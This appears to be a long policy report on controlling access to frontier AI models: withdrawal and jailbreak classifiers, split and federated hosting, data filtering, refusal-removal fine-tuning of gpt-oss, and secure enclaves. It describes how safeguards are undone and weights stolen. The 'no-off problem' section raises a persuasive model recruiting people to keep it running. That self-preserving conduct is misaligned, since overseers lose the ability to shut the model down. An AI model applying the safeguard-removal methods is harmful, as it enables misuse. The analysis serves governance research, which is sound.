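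By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity. In the draft, severity depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily other people could find it.

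The episode shows that withdrawal works. Within hours of an order, a company removed a model from a very large number of users, none of whom had a copy. It then changed the filter for all of them at once.

The suspension also shows that withdrawal can be imprecise. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic could only exclude everyone, because it had never needed to know its customers' nationality. Mythos 5 was easier to restore selectively, presumably because Anthropic had vetted each organisation that used it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now need to evaluate whether to check users' nationality. More checks would allow narrower suspensions, but every user would have to hand over more personal information, and a government could more easily choose who may use a model.

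### Imperfect filters and dual-use requests

Hosted access hasn't prevented serious misuse. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's tools to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. Fortune (2026) reports that AI did most of the tactical work without human help. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

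Its answer is to use several defences together, so that breaking through is slow and expensive and the company has time to notice. This makes sense against a hacker who needs many attempts over several days. It offers less protection against someone who needs only one dangerous answer, because the company can't take that answer back when it later checks the logs.

Stricter filters block more legitimate work. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Better classifiers can only partly solve this, because an engineer who wants to test a repair and a criminal who wants to break in may send exactly the same words.

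Vetting avoids the problem by checking the person and the purpose. This is sensible, but it favours those who can prove who they are. An established security company can document its work more easily than a student or an unpaid maintainer of free software. Vetted customers can also lie, lose control of their accounts, or resell access they obtained honestly.

### The privacy cost of logs

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' requests and answers for 30 days. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It kept the data because some attacks extend over many requests. OpenAI made the same point about its own models in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

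Many companies had bought "zero data retention", under which the provider's software analyses each exchange and then discards it. Businesses with confidential data objected to the new retention requirement. At one stage Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for vetted cybersecurity access, excluded organisations with zero retention. Anthropic backed away from the requirement in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

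OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to detect misuse without reading their customers' messages. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related exchanges and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text. The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure or hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, runs automated checks on logs in the customer's own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

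The two designs divide control differently. An alert to the customer is useful if an employee misuses the model or a thief takes over an account, but much less useful if the customer is the attacker. With OpenAI's signal, the provider at least learns that something is wrong, though it has less evidence for deciding whether to suspend anyone. Anthropic's system also isn't ready for everyone, and *Claude Fable 5.2* states that eligible customers can keep using the model with zero retention until it is. For those customers, Anthropic has for now given up the stored record it introduced as a safeguard in June.

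### Private hosting and deep research

Structured access gives up much of what people value in open weights, and Shevlane suggests ways to recover some of it. Customers could fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, with the developer vetting the changes. Researchers who want to examine the weights could send in a program, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he adds that developers could offer saved versions from earlier in training, so that outsiders could study how an ability emerged. Trusted researchers could have special logins with deeper access than paying customers get.

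All of these proposals face the same trade-off, because the more of a model's inner workings a researcher can see, the easier it becomes to rebuild the model. Shevlane leaves open how much a developer could safely reveal. Because researchers would also depend on the goodwill of the company they were investigating, he suggests that governments could require developers to allow a minimum of outside research, and that a neutral third party could decide who gets access to what. For universities and small laboratories that can't afford to run a hosted service, he proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to set the terms of access.

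None of this helps people who need the model to run where they are. Shevlane's example is a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection. A hospital that may not let patient records leave the building has a similar problem. Storing the logs on site wouldn't be enough, because each request would still travel to a server elsewhere. The hospital would need a copy of the model inside the building, and the developer would no longer be the only one holding the weights.

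## Federated deployment: one model among several holders

A hospital with its own copy of a model could let patients and visiting researchers use it without giving them the weights. Federated deployment would do the same on a larger scale, with a few hospitals, universities or companies running a model for everyone else. If these holders also shared decisions about access, no single company could cut people off. How well this works depends on what each holder receives.

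### Three arrangements with one name

People use "federated" for at least three arrangements. In the simplest, several hosts each get a full copy of the model and promise to follow common rules. Customers can already buy the same model through different companies, and Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud partners at 48 percent. But a cloud company may supply only the machines and billing, while the developer keeps the weights and makes the rules. In a real federation, each host could run the model without anyone else's permission.

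A developer can also split a model into parts and give one to each holder. Nobody then has the whole model, and the holders have to work together to answer a request.

Federated learning is a way to train a shared model. Several hospitals could use it to learn from all their patients' scans without any scan leaving its hospital. A central server sends each hospital the current model, each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns the changes, and the server combines them into a new version. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) points out that the main purpose is to keep data private, and that the method typically assumes honest participants whose devices can hold the model. It protects the scans but gives every participant the weights. Some projects combine federated learning with split models, according to the survey *Democratizing LLM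 Training with the Edge* (2026), so a project described as federated may not give every participant all the weights.

The table shows who has each of the four powers.

| Arrangement | See | Refuse | Withdraw | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies at several hosts | Each host, for its own users | Each host, but users can try another | Only all hosts together | Only if every host installs the fix |
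| One model in parts, all of them needed | Mainly the holders of the first and last parts | Any holder | Any holder | All holders together |
| Federated learning | Each participant, for its own copy | Each participant, for its own copy | Nobody | The central server, if participants accept the new version |

When each host has a full copy of the model, the most lenient host effectively decides who gets access, because someone refused by four hosts can go to the fifth. A thief also needs to break into only one host. Contracts and inspections can narrow the differences between hosts, and secure enclaves could stop each host from reading the copy it runs, but every extra host is still another place where control can fail.

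### Running a model in parts

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) examines whether several parties could train and run a model so that each had to consent to every use. A neural network consists of layers, and each layer does a calculation on the numbers it receives from the layer before. The layers can therefore sit on different people's computers.

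Suppose Alice has the first layer of a model and Bob has the rest, so the model runs only while both take part. Alice runs a request through her layer and sends Bob the resulting numbers, called activations. Bob runs these through the remaining layers and gets the answer. During training, Bob also measures how wrong the answer was, works out how to adjust his weights, and sends Alice the numbers she needs to adjust hers.

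A veto is less useful to a holder who can't see what the model is doing. If three people each run one part of a chatbot, the one in the middle receives only activations, which don't plainly show whether a user is asking about a tumour or a toxin. That person can refuse to take part at all, but can only refuse a particular request if the first holder reports it honestly. The group would need a shared log or a filter that everyone trusted.

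### Recovering a missing part

Alice might decide to do without Bob and train replacements for his layers. Martic and colleagues call this the problem of model completion: if someone has all the training data and some of the trained weights, how much more training do they need to recover the original performance? They measured the difficulty as a fraction:

difficulty = cost of reaching a given performance by retraining ÷ cost of reaching it the first time

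A result of 0 means that replacing the missing part required no resources, and a result of 1 means that having the other parts saved none.

To measure this, the researchers trained a model, replaced the weights in one part of it (usually a layer) with new random weights, and trained it again. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also used programs that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA learned tasks in the three-dimensional worlds of DeepMind Lab.

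For the image classifiers, full recovery took about 34 to 44 percent of the original training. Partial recovery took much less. To regain 80 percent of the improvement from training, AlexNet needed 8 to 22 percent of the training it had originally taken to reach that level, and ResNet50 needed 8 percent or less. ResNet50 has connections that skip over layers, which probably spread what the model has learned more evenly, so losing one part does less damage.

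The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to recover full performance. The first layer of A3C has only 8,192 of the model's roughly 1.27 million weights, but recovering without it took about two thirds of the original training. Recovery took only a third when the missing layer was a later one with nearly 1.2 million weights. A likely reason is that every later layer depends on the first, so a fault there disrupts all of them.

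The game-playing programs were generally harder to complete than the image classifiers. They learn from their own play, and a program with a missing layer plays too badly to produce useful experience. When the researchers kept Rainbow's record of games played by the trained version, full recovery took 39 to 52 percent of the original training. Without the record, it took about 70 percent. In DeepMind Lab, the typical figure was 39 to 51 percent, although individual runs varied a lot.

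If completing a model costs 40 percent as much as training it, completing one that cost $300 million to train would cost $120 million. Few criminals could afford that, but a rival company or a government could. Martic and colleagues also warn that their figures are upper limits, since an attacker may find a faster method than the few they tried. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to a modern chatbot. Splitting a model also doesn't prevent distillation, which requires none of its weights.

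### Parts that keep changing

Some networks let anyone with a computer join and hold part of a model. An attacker could leave and rejoin under different names, collecting another part each time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) describe a defence in which parts collected at different times don't work together. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that wants people to train models jointly and share the income, which won't work if a participant can take the whole model.

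If one holder doubles every number it sends and the next holder halves every number it receives, the model's answers stay the same. If the two holders instead build a new secret factor into their weights every 30 seconds, a part copied on Monday will not match a neighbouring part copied on Tuesday.

The real system uses a random matrix, T, in place of a single factor. If V stands for the last weights in one part and U for the first weights in the next, then

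V × U = (V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U)

because T and its inverse, T⁻¹, cancel out. The first holder replaces V with V × T, the second replaces U with T⁻¹ × U, and both delete T. The next change uses a new matrix on top of the old ones. Anyone who wants to join parts from distant rounds needs the product of all the matrices in between, which the holders have deleted.

The paper gives approximate formulas for an attacker's chances. If a model were split into 16 parts, with three copies of each, and its weights never changed, an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the machines could expect to have every part after about 33 rounds of reassignment. If the weights changed every 30 seconds, the attacker's estimated chance of success over a year would be about 2 in 100 billion.

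Long and colleagues tested the method on two language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes to their weights, the models predicted text practically as well as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made a 1-billion-weight model about 3 percent slower and took 10 percent more memory. When the researchers joined layers from different rounds, the resulting model performed about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a set level of accuracy took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch.

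These tests were all simulations on single machines, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. Anyone who controls every part at the same moment has a working model. The paper also acknowledges a serious drawback, that nobody can inspect or disable the weights. This could suit people who want to run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. The paper suggests that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but changing the weights does not ensure that anyone will.

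### Computing on secret shares

Secure multiparty computation hides the weights from the holders themselves. In a simplified version, three holders could share the weight 7 by keeping the numbers 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7. No holder can work out the weight from its own number. To add two shared weights, each holder adds its own two numbers. Multiplication requires the holders to exchange messages, and a neural network does an enormous amount of it.

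In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the extra computing for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate jointly without revealing their inputs to each other, at more than 24 times the normal amount for each multiplication. For homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, the figure was more than 1,000 times. They concluded that neither method could handle training large networks. Later systems may be faster, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed proofs of concept for sharing control of a model in these ways as future work.

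Ordinary splitting adds little overhead, but its security depends entirely on how expensive retraining is. Secret sharing adds far more overhead, but a holder that steals too few shares learns nothing from them, however much computing power it has.

### Five holders, any three of whom can run the model

Suppose five universities share a model, and any three of them can run it. A threshold like this is a compromise between requiring every holder to take part, in which case one power cut can stop the service for everyone, and giving every holder a full copy, which one dishonest employee can leak.

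They could do this by cutting the model into ten parts, one for each pair of universities, and giving each part to the three universities outside that pair. Each university then has six parts. Any two universities together lack exactly one part, while any three have all ten.

If one university refuses a request, the other four can still answer it, so a single objector can avoid taking part but can't protect the public from a use that three others approve. Blocking a use takes three refusals, because that leaves only two universities, one short of the number needed. Three universities can also withdraw the model permanently by deleting their parts, or make a correction permanent by deleting their parts of the old version.

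If hackers compromise two universities, they get nine of the ten parts. They can't run the model yet, but they can try to retrain the missing tenth, and the experiments on model completion suggest that this would cost much less than training the whole model from scratch. If the universities had used secret shares instead, the hackers would have learned nothing about the weights. In either case, the hackers could corrupt the model's answers by sending false numbers, so the universities would need to check one another's work.

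If three of the five universities collude, they can assemble the entire model, remove its limits and run it without telling the other two. No later vote can take that copy back. Splitting the weights into secret shares doesn't prevent this, because any three holders have enough shares to reconstruct them. Requiring four holders to run the model would make theft harder, since four would have to collude, but any two universities could then stop the service.

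A threshold still makes theft much less likely. Suppose each university has a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, and the break-ins are independent. With five full copies, the yearly chance that the model is stolen is about 23 percent. With secret shares and a threshold of three, it falls to about 0.12 percent. But the break-ins won't be independent if all five universities use the same cloud company or the same faulty software. Five universities in one country would also have to obey the same government order, so sharing a model among them would do little for foreigners who feared a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension.

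### The largest networks so far

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, is one of the largest trained over the internet. The newsletter Import AI (2025) had predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) confirms that Covenant-72B's training was under way that month. Every participant held a full copy of the model. Anyone could join in principle, but Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, notes that each participant needed eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Despite its decentralised training, the finished model is an ordinary open-weight model. 0G, a company with a rival system for training models of up to 107 billion weights, acknowledges that it is free to download.

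Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, trained a larger model, Orion-100B, by splitting its 100 billion weights into 16 parts. It ran three copies of each part, using 48 separate chips in total, in five American data centres. The company says training ran about 65 percent as fast as it would have in a single data centre. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money. The model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by then, so it demonstrates the method but isn't useful as a model.

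Pluralis trained a much smaller model for longer. *Agora* (2026) describes a public run in which 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Pluralis also ran a few machines of its own. No participant ever had all the weights. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so this run took about 40 times as much computing as training Orion-100B did.

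Several holders can also run a large model together. Petals, a volunteer system, has produced up to six tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, which is slow but usable for conversation. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports benchmarks of a system at up to 75.8 billion weights across three hosts on the public internet.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time. The computing used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the leading companies, and at those rates would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thought it unlikely to catch up within the decade, though even a smaller gap would matter for rules that depend on monitoring large data centres.

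Long is more optimistic about what payment could achieve. He points out that Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Epoch AI compared costs instead of electricity use, valuing Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly enough for a one-gigawatt AI site. This comparison seems fairer because mining chips can't train a model, so a network would have to pay for AI chips.

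### A network without an off switch

The five universities have names and addresses, so a court could order three of them to stop, but an open network may have thousands of anonymous participants in many countries. Long calls the resulting difficulty of shutting a model down the "no-off problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the networks his own company is trying to build.

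A company can cut the power to its servers if a model turns out to be dangerous. In an open network, the model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold all its parts. To stop it, participants would have to leave together and quickly, although each earns money by staying. Newcomers who could take their places would have to turn down the same income. Long adds that a persuasive model might recruit people to keep it running.

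During training, outsiders might be able to ruin a dangerous run by joining it and contributing bad work. But a network's developers have good reason to get better at detecting bad work, and Long concedes that perfect checks would remove this option. Governments might then have to disrupt communications between the machines.

Long still expects such networks to reduce the overall risk. Everyone could know what data and methods went into the model, whereas companies keep these secret. Small countries could own a share of a leading model instead of renting one. Developers who pooled their computers would have less reason to race each other. And because no participant could extract the weights, no one could remove the safeguards on their own, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

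The comparison with open weights is the most convincing of these points, since downloaded copies can't be shut off either. But unlike a hosted service, the network can't withdraw a model, and publishing the training data doesn't make up for that. Shared ownership also doesn't guarantee careful rules. Long proposes allocating ownership by how much computing people contribute, so the owners would be those with the most chips and a financial interest in keeping the model running. People who might be harmed by the model would have no vote unless they bought a share.

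Giving full copies of a model to more hosts, or to every participant in federated learning, doesn't require them to make decisions together. An open network in which each host holds part of the model does make the hosts depend on one another, but nobody in particular is accountable for what they do together. Authority is both shared and accountable only when a known group holds the parts, sees the requests and can outvote a member. Such a federation could serve millions of people without giving them the weights, so it does answer premise 1. It doesn't help people who want to run and modify a complete model on their own.

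## Open weights with dangerous abilities removed

People who want a complete model of their own need its weights, and under premise 2, they can then remove its limits. For example, a developer could try to get around this by publishing a model that is good at most things but knows too little about dangerous viruses to help anyone make a weapon.

### Refusals, tamper resistance and missing knowledge

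Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, alter the finished model in a way meant to survive later modification, or leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves its knowledge in the weights, so someone who retrains it to comply doesn't have to teach it biology. OpenAI did this retraining on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. Some open models barely refuse in the first place. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it.

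Methods of the second kind try to erase or scramble what a finished model knows about a subject. Dangerous and harmless science share much of their vocabulary and reasoning, so erasing one tends to damage the other, a problem that *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "concept bleeding". The erasure is also shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. A model can even lose its protection by accident, as one soon did when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text.

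A safeguard built by filtering the training data might last longer than one that removes an ability after training, because an attacker would have to teach the model the subject instead of recovering what it had already learned.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 percent contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. In one version of the filter, a small AI classifier then chose which of the remaining documents to remove. This took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. A stricter version removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training data.

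The researchers tested the models with questions on subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. On a harder version that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was unaffected.

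The team then fine-tuned the models on relevant scientific text to try to teach them what filtering had removed from their training data. The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods applied after training did.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology paper well when given its summary. Adding one of the scrambling methods helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. This suggests that experts would gain little from the model, but a novice may need one to explain the paper.

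Ten thousand steps is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

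### Tests from 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later confirmed that filtering works and found that it gets more effective as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then had it erased.

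Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that predict the properties of proteins. Biologists use such models to design new molecules, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that contained no viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

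However, restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins cost less than $80. The cost rises with model size and might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, and an attacker would not have to pay experts to assemble it. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed data is scarce.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text in several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no effect on the model's biology scores. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when only half of their training data was labelled by subject. The filter missed the unlabelled material, and the model learned the forbidden subjects about as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 percent of its training.

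Roland and colleagues suggest a different design, in which a model has a large general part and a small module for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology mainly adjusts the virology module. The developer can later switch that module off, leaving a model much like one trained on filtered data. The developer could keep the complete model on its servers for vetted users and publish a version without the sensitive modules. The method worked in models of up to 5 billion weights. But the attack in their tests used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the tests show little about how well the method would withstand a determined attacker.

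All these models are much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody has shown that the results hold at that size. *Position* (2026), a critique of methods for controlling AI behaviour, also raises the political objection that filtering can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. If someone filters a public collection of text, other developers who train on it can unknowingly pass the gaps on to their models.

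### The gpt-oss test

OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. Besides removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to do as well as possible at biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

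The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model was generally the best at biology among the open models compared, but usually by a small margin.

Training on hacking achieved even less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with security.

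OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results. The test was stricter than checking whether the released model refuses, since it measured what the model could do after someone removed the refusals. But it covered only what OpenAI's own team achieved with 2025 methods, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or better tools might have produced a more dangerous model.

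### Why hacking is harder to leave out

The faults that limited gpt-oss at hacking also make a general assistant worse, and every developer was trying to fix them. In April 2026, eight months after the gpt-oss release, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Biology is easier to separate from general ability because much of it consists of particular experimental findings. A model can't easily work out from general principles which conditions a virus needs to grow. It has to learn this from documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight model Inkling, makes this argument but treats it as a hypothesis. A model that reasons well enough might still work out some of what was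 left out.

A developer could delete every article about hacking from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, as long as it was good at programming. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding what the program does, and a programmer needs the same understanding to repair it. The attacker can supply the remaining facts by giving the model the program's code, and filtering is weakest when the missing facts are in the prompt.

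Some experiments seem to show otherwise. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity from their models, along with virology and nuclear physics. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that makes a model do badly on questions about offensive hacking while it still answers general computing questions. But neither experiment tested whether a model could break into anything. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the text of research papers, and the other experiment used questions and answers. Roland and colleagues also say clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

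Premise 2 is therefore true of refusals and only partly true of missing knowledge. A developer can probably publish a model with strong general abilities and weak knowledge of dangerous biology, which would hinder people who lack the data or skill to retrain it. But developers can't yet publish a model that is excellent at programming and reliably bad at hacking, so for hacking, the safe limit on open release depends on the model's overall capability.

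### Judging a release by what it adds

A dangerous model may add little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that the proper measure is marginal risk, which Zhang defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already available. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could write the same exploit.

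OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" capability level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well. Thinking Machines released Inkling on similar grounds, after versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models.

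The reply is valid within limits, but the comparison depends on what other developers have already published, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone. GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's tasks, now counts as an existing tool in that comparison.

Small increases in risk also add up. If each new open model scored 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release would look alarming, but ten would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Developers can use marginal risk to establish that one release makes little difference, but not to decide where a series of releases should stop.

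### Release in stages

In 2019 OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-2 model over nine months, starting with weaker versions so that it could notice problems before releasing the full model. The post *Staged release* observes that the term "staged release" has since become vaguer. In current proposals, the stages are often different forms of access. Thinking Machines would start with hosted access for a small group of defenders, who could repair their systems first. Vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers could examine its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence would justify each step.

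Tse and colleagues propose "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Their test considers where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish now could therefore become acceptable once defences improve. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a firmer rule that allows open weights for the lower two of its three tiers but not for the most advanced systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

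These proposals depend heavily on the tests. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. If Krueger is right, a strict reading of that standard would block the open release of almost every advanced model. Allowing developers to publish unless a test finds danger would let through any dangers the tests missed, and nobody could recall the model afterwards.

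The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would give hospitals and researchers their own copies without making the weights public. But an approved user could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

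## Secure enclaves: running a model without being able to read it

An approved user can leak a model's weights only if they can read them. A developer could send a hospital an encrypted copy that the hospital's machine decrypts only inside a secure enclave. Doctors could use the complete model on patient records that never leave the building, but nobody there could copy the weights or retrain the model to stop refusing. If enclaves work, premise 2 is false, because the hospital has the weights and still can't remove the limits.

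Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network, but not while the model is running, because the chips have to calculate with the unencrypted numbers. On a normal computer, the administrator can read whatever is in memory. In an enclave, the processor encrypts the memory with its own keys and blocks access by the operating system, the debugging tools and the administrator.

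Enclaves are much faster than methods that compute directly on encrypted data. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an enclave system for language models, cites one such method that produces about 0.2 tokens a second. The paper's system added less than 10 percent to the time a graphics chip spent on each request to a small Llama model, not counting any slowdown from the chip's built-in encryption.

### From the chip's key to the first answer

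In 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA published a reference architecture (a design for other companies to follow) that shows how a developer can run a secret model on a customer's machines. The developer first encrypts the weights and decides which software and hardware may have the key. The remaining steps below draw on NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and on *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

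1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key, the root key, into each chip. Nobody should be able to extract it, but anyone can check a signature that traces back to it.
2. As the enclave starts, the hardware measures its software by calculating a short fingerprint of each program. Changing a single line of a program changes the fingerprint.
3. The enclave contacts a key service, which sends it a new random number. The hardware then signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprints and the state of the chips. This is remote attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement after altering the software.
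4. The key service compares the statement with the developer's approved list. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can open. It refuses if the software is unfamiliar, for example, or if a security feature is off.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
6. The model answers requests, while the weights outside the enclave stay encrypted.
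7. When the enclave next needs the key, the service checks it again and can refuse.

Refusing the next key doesn't stop a machine that already has one. NVIDIA's sequence ends when the model starts taking requests, and an enclave might then run for months without a restart. To be able to withdraw the model, a developer would have to approve only software that shuts down after, say, a week unless it gets a new key.

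Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for especially risky models, the developer keep the key service offline except when an enclave needs it, to give thieves fewer chances to attack it. But the more often the copies must renew their keys, the more often the service must be online.

### Gemini and Claude on customers' premises

Google sells its Gemini models in this form. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the version for customers' own data centres can keep data encrypted during processing, on ordinary processors and Nvidia's AI chips. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single Dell machine with eight Nvidia chips. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (VentureBeat, 2026) explains that the machine holds the weights only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Customers can keep the machine in their own buildings,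 disconnected from the internet and from Google. A month later, Nvidia announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with the same kind of protection, and said that models from SpaceXAI would follow.

Customers can use Gemini on confidential documents, decide which employees have access and keep their own logs. Google also supplies tools that detect harmful content and enforce a company's policies, but these are meant to help the customer supervise its staff and do little to help Google supervise the customer.

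Claude followed on 2 December 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through a service called AWS AI Factories. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) explains that the customer provides space, power and cooling, while Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and operates the machines. The machines serve only that customer or a group it chooses, such as several agencies of one government.

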